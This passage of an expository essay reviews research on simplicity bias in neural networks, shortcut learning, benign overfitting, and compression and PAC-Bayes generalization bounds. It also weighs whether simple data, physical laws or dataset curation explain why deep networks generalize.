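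Here, "complex" refers to frequency, meaning how rapidly the label changes from one input to nearby ones. The three versions of the target differ in frequency, and ReLU networks prefer functions that are simple in this sense. All three versions have about the same Kolmogorov complexity, since a one-line program computes each of them and replacing 10 with 4 does not make the program longer.

### Which parts of a network set the preference

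Teney and colleagues also measured the complexity of random functions from many network designs, using frequency, the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate the function, and compressibility. The three measures largely agreed. Networks with ReLU almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, more layers and larger weights made the functions much more complex. Two common components lowered or stabilized complexity: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Wider layers increase capacity but had no effect on complexity.

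They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, by adding up sine waves and giving each frequency the same prior weight. It can be trained like any other network, but they describe it as "practically useless".

A related comparison replaces training with random guessing. Chiang and colleagues had found that networks with randomly guessed weights often predict well, as long as they fit the training data. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this with a different measure of training error, but not with the sine-wave network. Neither network was trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error, so gradient descent can't explain the difference between them.

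In another experiment, Teney and colleagues started a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complex function, and training still did not produce a complex solution. They conclude that the network's design influences the complexity of both the starting function and the final one, and that the first does not itself cause the second. This is compatible with Mingard and colleagues' results, because the size of the weights in tanh networks affects which functions are common among networks with similar weights, as well as where training begins.

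### Searching for a better bias

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and three colleagues let a search procedure choose the activation function. They described the function by its height at about 50 points and joined these with straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. The search consists of two nested loops:

1. The inner loop trains a network with the current activation function, using fresh starting weights and a new division of the data.
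2. The outer loop measures the error on held-out examples and adjusts the activation function to reduce it.

The search rewards only accuracy. Complexity is measured afterwards, by how much a network's output goes up and down along a straight line between two training examples.

For image classification, the search found almost nothing to improve. When it started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is already widely used. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that looked very different but did no better.

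They then used the same images but required the network to output the class as a number, such as a value close to 7 for a picture of a seven. Standard networks did worse on this version, and the learned activation functions clearly helped. More complex networks were more accurate on the numerical version but not on the original one. So the complexity of a target depends on how the question is posed as well as on the images.

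On 16 tables of real data, ordinary ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. These networks changed their predictions abruptly at particular values of single columns, as trees do. The best level of complexity varied from table to table. On some tables, low complexity was best and ReLU did well, so ReLU's usual bias toward simplicity suits some tabular data.

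The largest gains came on 22 arithmetic and similar tasks. Networks using a single activation function, learned on all of the tasks together, reached an average accuracy of 61.5 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for ReLU networks. On modular addition, networks with learned functions reached high accuracy about ten times sooner. ReLU networks often show "grokking" on such tasks, meaning they fit the training data long before they predict new cases well. The learned functions essentially removed this delay, though some of the networks became less accurate with further training.

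Searching through so many activation functions might improve any network, whatever its bias. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the same search helped very little on images. A more serious problem is that the search can change more than complexity. On photographs of house numbers, for example, ReLU networks and networks with learned functions differed in accuracy even when they were equally complex. Some of the gains elsewhere may also come from properties that nobody has measured.

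### When an easy feature hides a better one

A simplicity bias can also lead a network to rely on the wrong part of the input. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each input has 50 features. In one dataset, the sign of one feature gives the label. The values of every other feature fall into five bands that alternate between the two labels, so a rule based on one of them needs four thresholds instead of one. Each feature alone is enough to predict every label.

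To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference. Similarly, networks trained on pictures that always paired a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck, used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

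These results do not contradict the second razor, because the digit still predicts the label perfectly on new pictures from the same source. The network fails only if the source changes, for example to one that pairs digits and vehicles at random. But Shah and colleagues also made the simplest feature uninformative for 10 percent of the examples. A rule that uses only that feature can then be at most 95 percent accurate, while a rule that uses any one of the other 49 can still reach 100 percent. The networks still relied only on the simplest feature, so here the bias increases error on new data from the same source, although the dataset is artificial and the increase is small.

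Later work has extended these findings. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and establishes that it occurs in them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for a network than others.

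Teney's two studies also show that this behaviour can change with the network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues placed a band of colour next to each handwritten digit, so that both the colour and the digit predicted the label. Networks with a preference for low complexity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digits was highest in networks that preferred intermediate complexity, and fell when the preferred complexity was higher. In the later study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, ReLU networks were given a digit and a photograph together and learned nothing usable from the photograph. With a different activation function, the networks used the photograph, but after enough further training they again relied mainly on the digit.

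*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if engineers have failed for decades to solve a problem, a very simple rule that appears to solve it probably relies on a coincidental pattern in the dataset. The paper proposes using a low-capacity network to detect such shortcuts. This is a good reason to distrust simple rules on some problems, but it depends on knowing beforehand that the problem is hard.

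### One preference, many regression problems

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, kept the preference fixed and varied the data, in a setting simple enough for proofs. Shamir studied linear rules, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. When there are more features than examples, many rules fit the training data exactly, and standard training generally finds the one with the smallest weights. This rule may fit all the noise in the labels and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule, which researchers call benign overfitting. It can happen when the rule fits the noise through tiny adjustments to the weights of thousands of unimportant features, because these adjustments hardly affect new predictions.

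Shamir proved that this good outcome generally occurs if the true relation is linear apart from noise, but generally not otherwise. For example, suppose one feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is e^x, and the other features are random noise whose variance is proportional to the label. The best linear rule multiplies x, the only feature useful to a linear rule, by about 1.10. But in the rule with the smallest weights, the multiplier approaches zero as the numbers of examples and features grow. This happens because training in effect gives less weight to examples with larger noise features, which here exactly cancels the relation between x and the label.

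The paper also gives a more general argument. A rule that fits every training example exactly has zero training error no matter how mistakes are scored. Training therefore returns the same rule whether the user wants a low average squared error, for which the mean is the best prediction, or a low average absolute error, for which the median is best. If the noise is lopsided, the mean and median differ, so one rule cannot be nearly optimal for both goals.

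Shamir found that classification is much more favourable, because a rule only has to get the sign right. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that, under some other measures of weight size, benign overfitting can depend heavily on whether the inputs follow a bell curve. In all of these results, "simple" means having small weights rather than a short description, but they still show that the same preference can be nearly ideal for one source of data and misleading for another.

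### Bias against target

The experiments with networks differ in the strength of the network's bias toward simplicity and the complexity of the target. "Complex" here means complex by each study's own measure.

| | Simple target | Complex target |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong simplicity bias** | Low error on simple yes-or-no functions; lower error on MNIST and CIFAR-10; learns the remainder task with M = 10 | Poor on very complex yes-or-no functions; fails on the remainder task with M = 7 and M = 4; less accurate on many tables |
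| **Weaker bias, or a preference for complexity** | Much higher error on simple yes-or-no functions; higher error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Also poor on very complex yes-or-no functions; some tuned networks learn the remainder task with M = 7 and M = 4; more accurate on many tables |

In the left-hand column, weakening the bias raises the error even though the data stay the same, so simplicity bias is a cause of good prediction on these targets. Along the top row, the bias stays the same but the target changes, and the bias goes from helping to either hurting or making no difference. The conditional reading predicts this, and Murphy found the same for decision trees. In the right-hand column, a network with a weaker bias does better only when the target has a pattern that the network happens to favour. Replacing a simplicity bias with a general bias toward complexity would not help with a target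 that looks random.

The studies in the table changed different parts of the network and measured complexity in different ways. The remainder task is the best single test because it varies both the network's preference and the target's complexity within one kind of problem. Its main weakness is that it was designed to be difficult for standard networks. The tables of real data do not have this weakness, but the search used on them could change more than complexity.

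Nearly all of these networks were also tiny by current standards, and most had very simple designs. There is much less evidence for language models. Goldblum and colleagues had found that untrained copies of GPT-2 slightly prefer simple sequences. Teney and colleagues changed the activation function in such copies, and the complexity of the sequences changed much as it had in small networks. They did not then train these models on text, so the experiment does not show whether a different preference would have made the models better or worse at predicting text.

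## Whether simple data complete the explanation for deep networks

If a simplicity bias helps only on suitable targets, an explanation of why deep networks generalize has to cover the data as well as the bias. The best-known explanations cover the bias much more fully than the data. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that this leaves a gap, which the word "simplicity" makes easy to overlook.

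### A perfect fit that does little harm

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) considers a two-class problem in which coin tosses replace 80 percent of the labels. Half of the tosses will match the original label, so 40 percent of all labels will be wrong. No rule can have an error below 40 percent on new data with the same noise, so a learner that fits its training labels perfectly has a generalization gap of at least 40 percentage points. Random guessing has an error of 50 percent, so a bound that explained why such a learner beats guessing would have to limit the gap to between 40 and 50 points, and no general theorem is that precise. Yet in experiments with this much noise, kernel methods fitted every training label and still came close to the lowest possible error.

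In a geometric example of how this can happen, the three corners of a triangle are training examples. All three should have the label 1, but noise has changed one label to −1. A rule labels each point inside the triangle by a weighted average of the corner labels, with more weight on nearer corners. The rule is wrong only in a small triangle around the noisy corner, which covers a quarter of the original triangle's area. With d features instead of two, the share is 1/2^d, which is less than one in a million for 20 features.

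Unlike that rule, a neural network has to be trained, and training must end at one of the many hypotheses that fit every example. Belkin proposes that training should end at the smoothest one, by some suitable measure, and calls this "a very pure form of the Occam's razor".

The principle of choosing the smoothest function that fits the training data perfectly would explain a pattern called double descent. As researchers add parameters to a model, its error on new data often falls at first, then rises until the model can just fit all the training examples, and then falls again. If a larger model can represent every function that a smaller one can, its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth as the smaller model's. In Belkin's example of curves fitted to the same points, the curve with 30 parameters overfits badly, but the one with 3,000 looks smooth. As Belkin notes, this explains lower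 error only if smoothness is the "right" inductive bias.

Wilson gives a similar explanation but measures simplicity by description length. Wilson adds that more parameters might help because large networks often compress to smaller files after training than small networks do. Wilson also argues that none of this is unique to neural networks. In one comparison, a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty on its higher-order terms did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, on three problems and at every sample size.

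### The step without a theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same three steps in all such explanations:

1. Training has an inductive bias, which picks one of the many hypotheses that fit perfectly.
2. This bias favours simple hypotheses.
3. Favouring simple hypotheses is good for generalization.

The first step has to be true of any learner. The second is partly a matter of naming, because any bias narrows the possibilities and could therefore count as a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object mainly to the third. The classical theorems connect a small generalization gap to the low capacity of a hypothesis class. Smoothness and description length are properties of individual hypotheses, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects either of them to good prediction in a comparable way. Researchers could reasonably call low capacity a kind of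 simplicity once they had proved its connection to generalization. In the new explanations, they call a property "simplicity" before proving such a connection, and the name makes the connection seem already proved.

One might object that classical learners also need a bias that suits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues agree, but point out that the classical guarantee on the gap holds even if the bias is unsuitable. Suppose only mangoes of medium softness are good. A buyer who tries to sort them with a straight line will see many errors on the training examples and know that something is wrong. With a network that can fit anything, the buyer couldn't tell this from the training error, which is zero whether or not the bias suits the data. The network's gap is small only if its bias happens to suit the data.

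In the random-label experiment of 2017, networks of the same design, trained in the same way, had a small gap between training and test performance with the true labels and a large one with random labels. No description of the network alone can account for that difference. The no-free-lunch theorems suggest that an explanation of learning is incomplete if it would apply just as well to data on which learning fails. For example, the ability to approximate any function does not explain why deep networks learn well, though people sometimes say it does. It gives no reason to expect training to find the right function, and many kernel methods have the same ability but often predict much worse.

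By the same reasoning, no method can guarantee that an AI system that learns human values from examples will extend them correctly to new cases, unless its designers assume something about how those values extend. The same limit applies to image classification, which works in practice, so it does not show that learning human values is impossible in practice.

The critique is right about the third step, but its suggestion that the assumption is hidden is less fair. Belkin states the condition, and Wilson says that natural data and neural networks share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. However, these explanations lack a good reason to believe that the two biases match.

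### Compression bounds as the missing link

Wilson's paper contains a theorem that does seem to apply to individual hypotheses. It is a general form of the guarantee for rules with short codewords, and it also covers rules that make training errors. If each hypothesis h has a prior weight P(h), such as two to the minus its length in bits, the following holds for every hypothesis at once after n training examples, with probability at least 1 − d:

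- error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

Related results, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, apply to probability distributions over hypotheses.

These bounds have improved a great deal. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained the first informative ones for networks of practical size, but called them "far from tight". In their example, a network with 90 percent accuracy in training and 70 percent in testing would have to compress to about 30 kilobytes for a sharp bound, roughly a tenth of the size they had achieved. By the formula above, a file of that size would limit the gap to about 26 points on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, compared with the actual gap of 20. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, then guaranteed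 an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. They concluded that compression "alone" is enough to explain many of the ways in which networks generalize.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such a bound is tight only if short hypotheses fit the data, and Lotfi and colleagues themselves describe networks as highly compressible "when paired with structured training datasets". Other bounds use the size of a network's weights, but they bound the whole class of networks with weights of that size, and they are usually uninformative for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

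Wilson had already replied to a related worry by pointing out that the prior does not have to be correct, because a badly chosen one makes the bound loose but not false. Researchers therefore don't need to assume that the data are simple. They can train the network, measure its training error and file size, and calculate the guarantee from those. The guarantee is a good reason to trust a particular network, but it doesn't explain why a short network could fit the labels, and with random labels none could. Compression bounds are a real advance because they let researchers check an assumption about the data after training, but the explanation still depends on the result of that check.

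Wilson also plays down the choice of language, because a program that translates one language into another takes up a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside datasets of many terabytes. But a few kilobytes matter for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. By the formula above, one extra kilobyte of description would by itself put the upper bound on the error of a network with no training errors above 23 percent.

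### Bounds that move when the error does not

A tight bound can also fail to explain why a network predicts well. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) proposes a test for whether a measure captures why networks generalize. The measure should stay roughly the same when a change in training hardly affects the error on new data, and it should change when the data become harder.

Many measures fail the first half of the test. One is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through a network. Zhang and Louis trained the same network on pictures of clothing with two standard training methods. With one method, the path norm was around 100,000 on small training sets and fell steadily as they grew. With the other, it was near 0.1, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. Reducing the second method's step size to a tenth raised the path norm above 100,000, but the error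 on new pictures barely changed.

Another measure, a PAC-Bayes bound based on how far the trained weights are from zero, was steadier but did not reflect differences in error between datasets. It gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the networks' errors on these differed widely. Zhang and Louis report that the tightest compression bound has problems in both its training-error term and its complexity term.

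A different kind of bound did much better. This bound is lower when a network with random weights is more likely to fit all the training labels. It ranked the three datasets correctly and rose steadily as the researchers corrupted more labels. It is a promising link between the network's bias and low error because it directly measures how well the bias matches the data, without needing to describe either as simple. Its main weakness is that it ignores how the network is trained, and the method used to calculate it leaves out the features that networks learn during training.

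### From the laws of physics to pictures of cats

These bounds can show that a network suits its data, but not why. One possible reason is that simple laws govern the world. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) make the most detailed case for this in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* They ask how networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can classify images. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 shades. Defining an arbitrary function that gives the probability that a picture shows a cat would require a separate number for each picture, which is far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe.

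The first half of their answer concerns where pictures come from. For a label y such as "cat", let H_y(x) be −ln p(x|y), where p(x|y) is the probability of the picture x among pictures of cats. By Bayes's theorem, a network that can calculate H_y for every label can also calculate how probable each label is for a given picture:

- p(y|x) is proportional to p(y) × e^(−H_y(x))

In physics, H corresponds to the energy of a system. This energy is often a polynomial of low order, so each of its terms multiplies only a few variables. Suppose that each term of H_y multiplies at most two pixel values. A million pixels form about 500 billion pairs. If only neighbouring pixels affect each other directly, which physicists call locality, about two million pairs remain in a square picture. If neighbours also affect each other in the same way everywhere, which is a symmetry, two numbers describe all of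 these terms, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical ones.

The second half concerns networks, which can calculate such polynomials cheaply. Near zero, a smooth activation function σ is close to a quadratic curve, and one can shift its input so that the curve bends there. In the following combination, everything then cancels except a multiple of u × v:

- σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)

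Four units are therefore enough to multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that the datasets people care about are a tiny fraction of all possible datasets, that networks work well on only a tiny fraction, and that the two fractions are "remarkably similar".

This argument is about what networks can represent, and Lin and colleagues say they do not address how networks learn. The networks that fitted random labels could represent those labels too. The argument therefore explains why a small enough network for recognizing cats exists, but not why training finds it among all the networks that fit the same examples. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, add that the functions networks use to tell dogs from cats may be quite complicated, even if the physics behind the pictures is simple.

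*The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (Chen 2022) treats simplicity as a basic principle of reasoning about nature, according to which simpler propositions are more likely to be laws, other things being equal. Applying the principle to whether propositions are true, instead of whether they are laws, would lead to a contradiction. A circle is a kind of ellipse, so the claim that planets move in circles cannot be more probable than the claim that they move in ellipses, but it can still be more likely to be the law. In *Laws of Physics* (2023), Chen says that nothing else justifies this principle. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Chen has connected the idea in recent talks to networks that fit their training data perfectly.

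Even if the laws of nature are simple, the functions that machine learning models have to learn may not be. A photograph also depends on where things are in the scene, and its label depends on which categories people use. Nor can the laws alone explain why standard networks generally suit photographs better than tables of house prices, since the same laws govern both.

### When the explanation goes in a circle

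Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a further problem for explanations that appeal to a simple world. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but someone who believes the world is simple because of that success cannot then use the world's simplicity to explain the success.

This kind of reasoning is not always circular. A doctor may infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection. The explanation is informative because there are other ways to detect an infection, such as a blood test. Similarly, an appeal to simple data needs evidence that does not come from successful learning. Lin and colleagues have such evidence for the laws of physics, which physicists discovered without neural networks, but much less for the step from laws to labels. Chen's principle is not meant to rest on evidence, so it can guide expectations but not explain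 why they come true. The compressed labels in Goldblum and colleagues' study are only partly independent of successful learning, because the researchers used trained networks to compress them.

### Data that people have prepared

The simplicity could also come from the way people make datasets. People decide what to record, sort it into categories and discard what does not fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the possibility, without endorsing it, that this process somehow leaves simple patterns in the data, which a flexible learner with a simplicity bias can find. They don't mean that people insert the patterns by hand, since an image network receives only the colour values of the pixels.

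Whether a network generalizes depends partly on the choice of labels. Suppose each photograph in CIFAR-10 were labelled by whether its number of bright pixels is odd or even. The pictures and the laws of physics would stay the same, and a short program could calculate the labels, but a standard network would almost certainly fail to predict them for new pictures. Nobody publishes such a dataset because nobody has a use for those labels. People want to separate cats from dogs, partly because they can already see the difference. As Batterman and Woodward note, people also come across few pictures that are halfway between the two.

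This account also has a circular version. If people keep the datasets on which learning works and drop the others, learning will appear to work on nearly everything. That would explain why published results look so favourable, but it would give no reason to expect success on the next dataset. A non-circular version would have to show that some feature of how people collect data makes the data learnable, for instance by comparing carefully prepared data with raw data from the same source. The account also applies less well to language models, because people wrote most of the text on the internet for other people, and companies gathered it with comparatively little preparation.

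### The statistics of photographs

Batterman and Woodward give a more limited explanation, mostly for images, and base it on measurements. In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a state park in New Jersey. They measured how much the brightness varies at each spatial frequency k, where a high frequency corresponds to fine detail. The variation S followed a power law, in which A is a constant for the overall contrast:

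- S(k) = A / k^(2 − 0.19)

A power law has the same form at every scale, so zooming in or out doesn't change these statistics. Averaging the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32 did not change the distribution of contrast. Even when Ruderman reduced every picture to pure black and white, the 0.19 in the formula rose only to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the pattern with a model of cardboard shapes dropped onto the ground, each painted a random shade of grey. Two pixels match if they come from the same shape and are otherwise unrelated. If the sizes of the shapes follow a power law, so do the statistics of the picture. Real photographs are similar, because brightness usually changes little within an object and jumps at its edge. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz later found power laws of this kind in the standard image collections that researchers use to train networks.

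Batterman and Woodward suggest that training suits such pictures because it favours functions with small weights, most of which are smooth. A table lacks this structure, since neighbouring columns may be unrelated. Networks should therefore do worse on tables, and they generally do worse there than decision trees. Teney and colleagues' experiments on tables also support this explanation. It is not circular, because Ruderman and Bialek made their measurements long before deep networks became good at recognizing images.

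Simple data do not complete the explanation, because pictures can be smooth even when the relation between pictures and labels is not. In the random-label experiment, the photographs kept all their statistics, but the networks still failed on new photographs. Levi and Oz generated artificial data that follow the same kind of power law but contain no objects to recognize. The statistics of the pictures can explain successful learning only if the labels depend on them in the right way.

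Batterman and Woodward have some evidence that simple data complete the explanation for deep networks. They measured how often two pixels a certain distance apart are both white in handwritten digits, and then how often groups of three pixels are all white. The measurements for groups of three distinguished the digits much better. They also cite experiments by Maria Refinetti and colleagues, in which networks first learned the average picture of each class, then how pairs of pixels vary together, and later more complicated patterns. These results connect the labels to the structure of the images, but most of the evidence comes from small pictures, and Batterman and Woodward only conjecture that the same is true of other kinds of data.

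One might reply that a preference for small weights effectively shrinks the network's hypothesis class, so the explanation is still about the network. Batterman and Woodward answer that it doesn't matter whether the preference is counted as part of the hypothesis class, because the network has the same preference when it trains on random labels, and the preference doesn't help it generalize then. Some helpful features of the data, such as the scarcity of pictures near the boundary between two classes, also don't restrict the network in any sense.

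They conclude that no single ranking of hypotheses can be right for every field. When an appeal to simplicity works, it does so because it reflects facts about the field. This agrees with Sober's view of parsimony in science and with the conditional reading. Sterkenburg and colleagues call such local explanations a retreat because they give up on a general principle. The retreat seems justified, because the local account has the best evidence of the three and also explains a failure. However, it requires a separate study of each field and doesn't explain why transformers do well on text, images and speech alike.

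### Whether short programs are enough

Some defenders of simplicity as a general principle describe training as a search for short programs, a rough and practical version of prediction with Solomonoff's universal prior. On this view, networks have the same bias toward short programs in every field, and they succeed on many kinds of task because most real tasks have short solutions.

The design of the network and the preparation of the training data both affect how well a network generalizes, more than they should if simple data and a preference for simplicity were the whole explanation. Convolutional networks assume that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. In data augmentation, engineers add altered copies of the training examples with the same labels, such as mirror images, which trains the network to recognize a mirror image of a cat as a cat. Both methods supply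 knowledge about pictures that a general preference for short programs does not contain.

Defenders can answer that such knowledge saves only a limited number of bits, so it should matter less as the dataset grows. Some evidence supports this. Wilson cites a finding that transformers, which have no built-in rule about shifted pictures, can end up treating them more consistently than convolutional networks do. In their 2017 study with random labels, Zhang and colleagues also switched off data augmentation and two other common aids to generalization, and networks trained on the true labels became only slightly less accurate. But the convolutional networks still had their assumption about patterns built in, which weakens this second piece of evidence.

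Training changes a network's weights and has no direct access to the shortest program for a function. Two networks can label every input identically but have different weights, and further training may take them in different directions. Ordinary training would almost never find a pseudorandom function from examples, even though an engineer could write one into the weights by hand. A network's bias is therefore narrower than a preference for short programs. For that bias to explain good prediction, the data must have short solutions that training can find.
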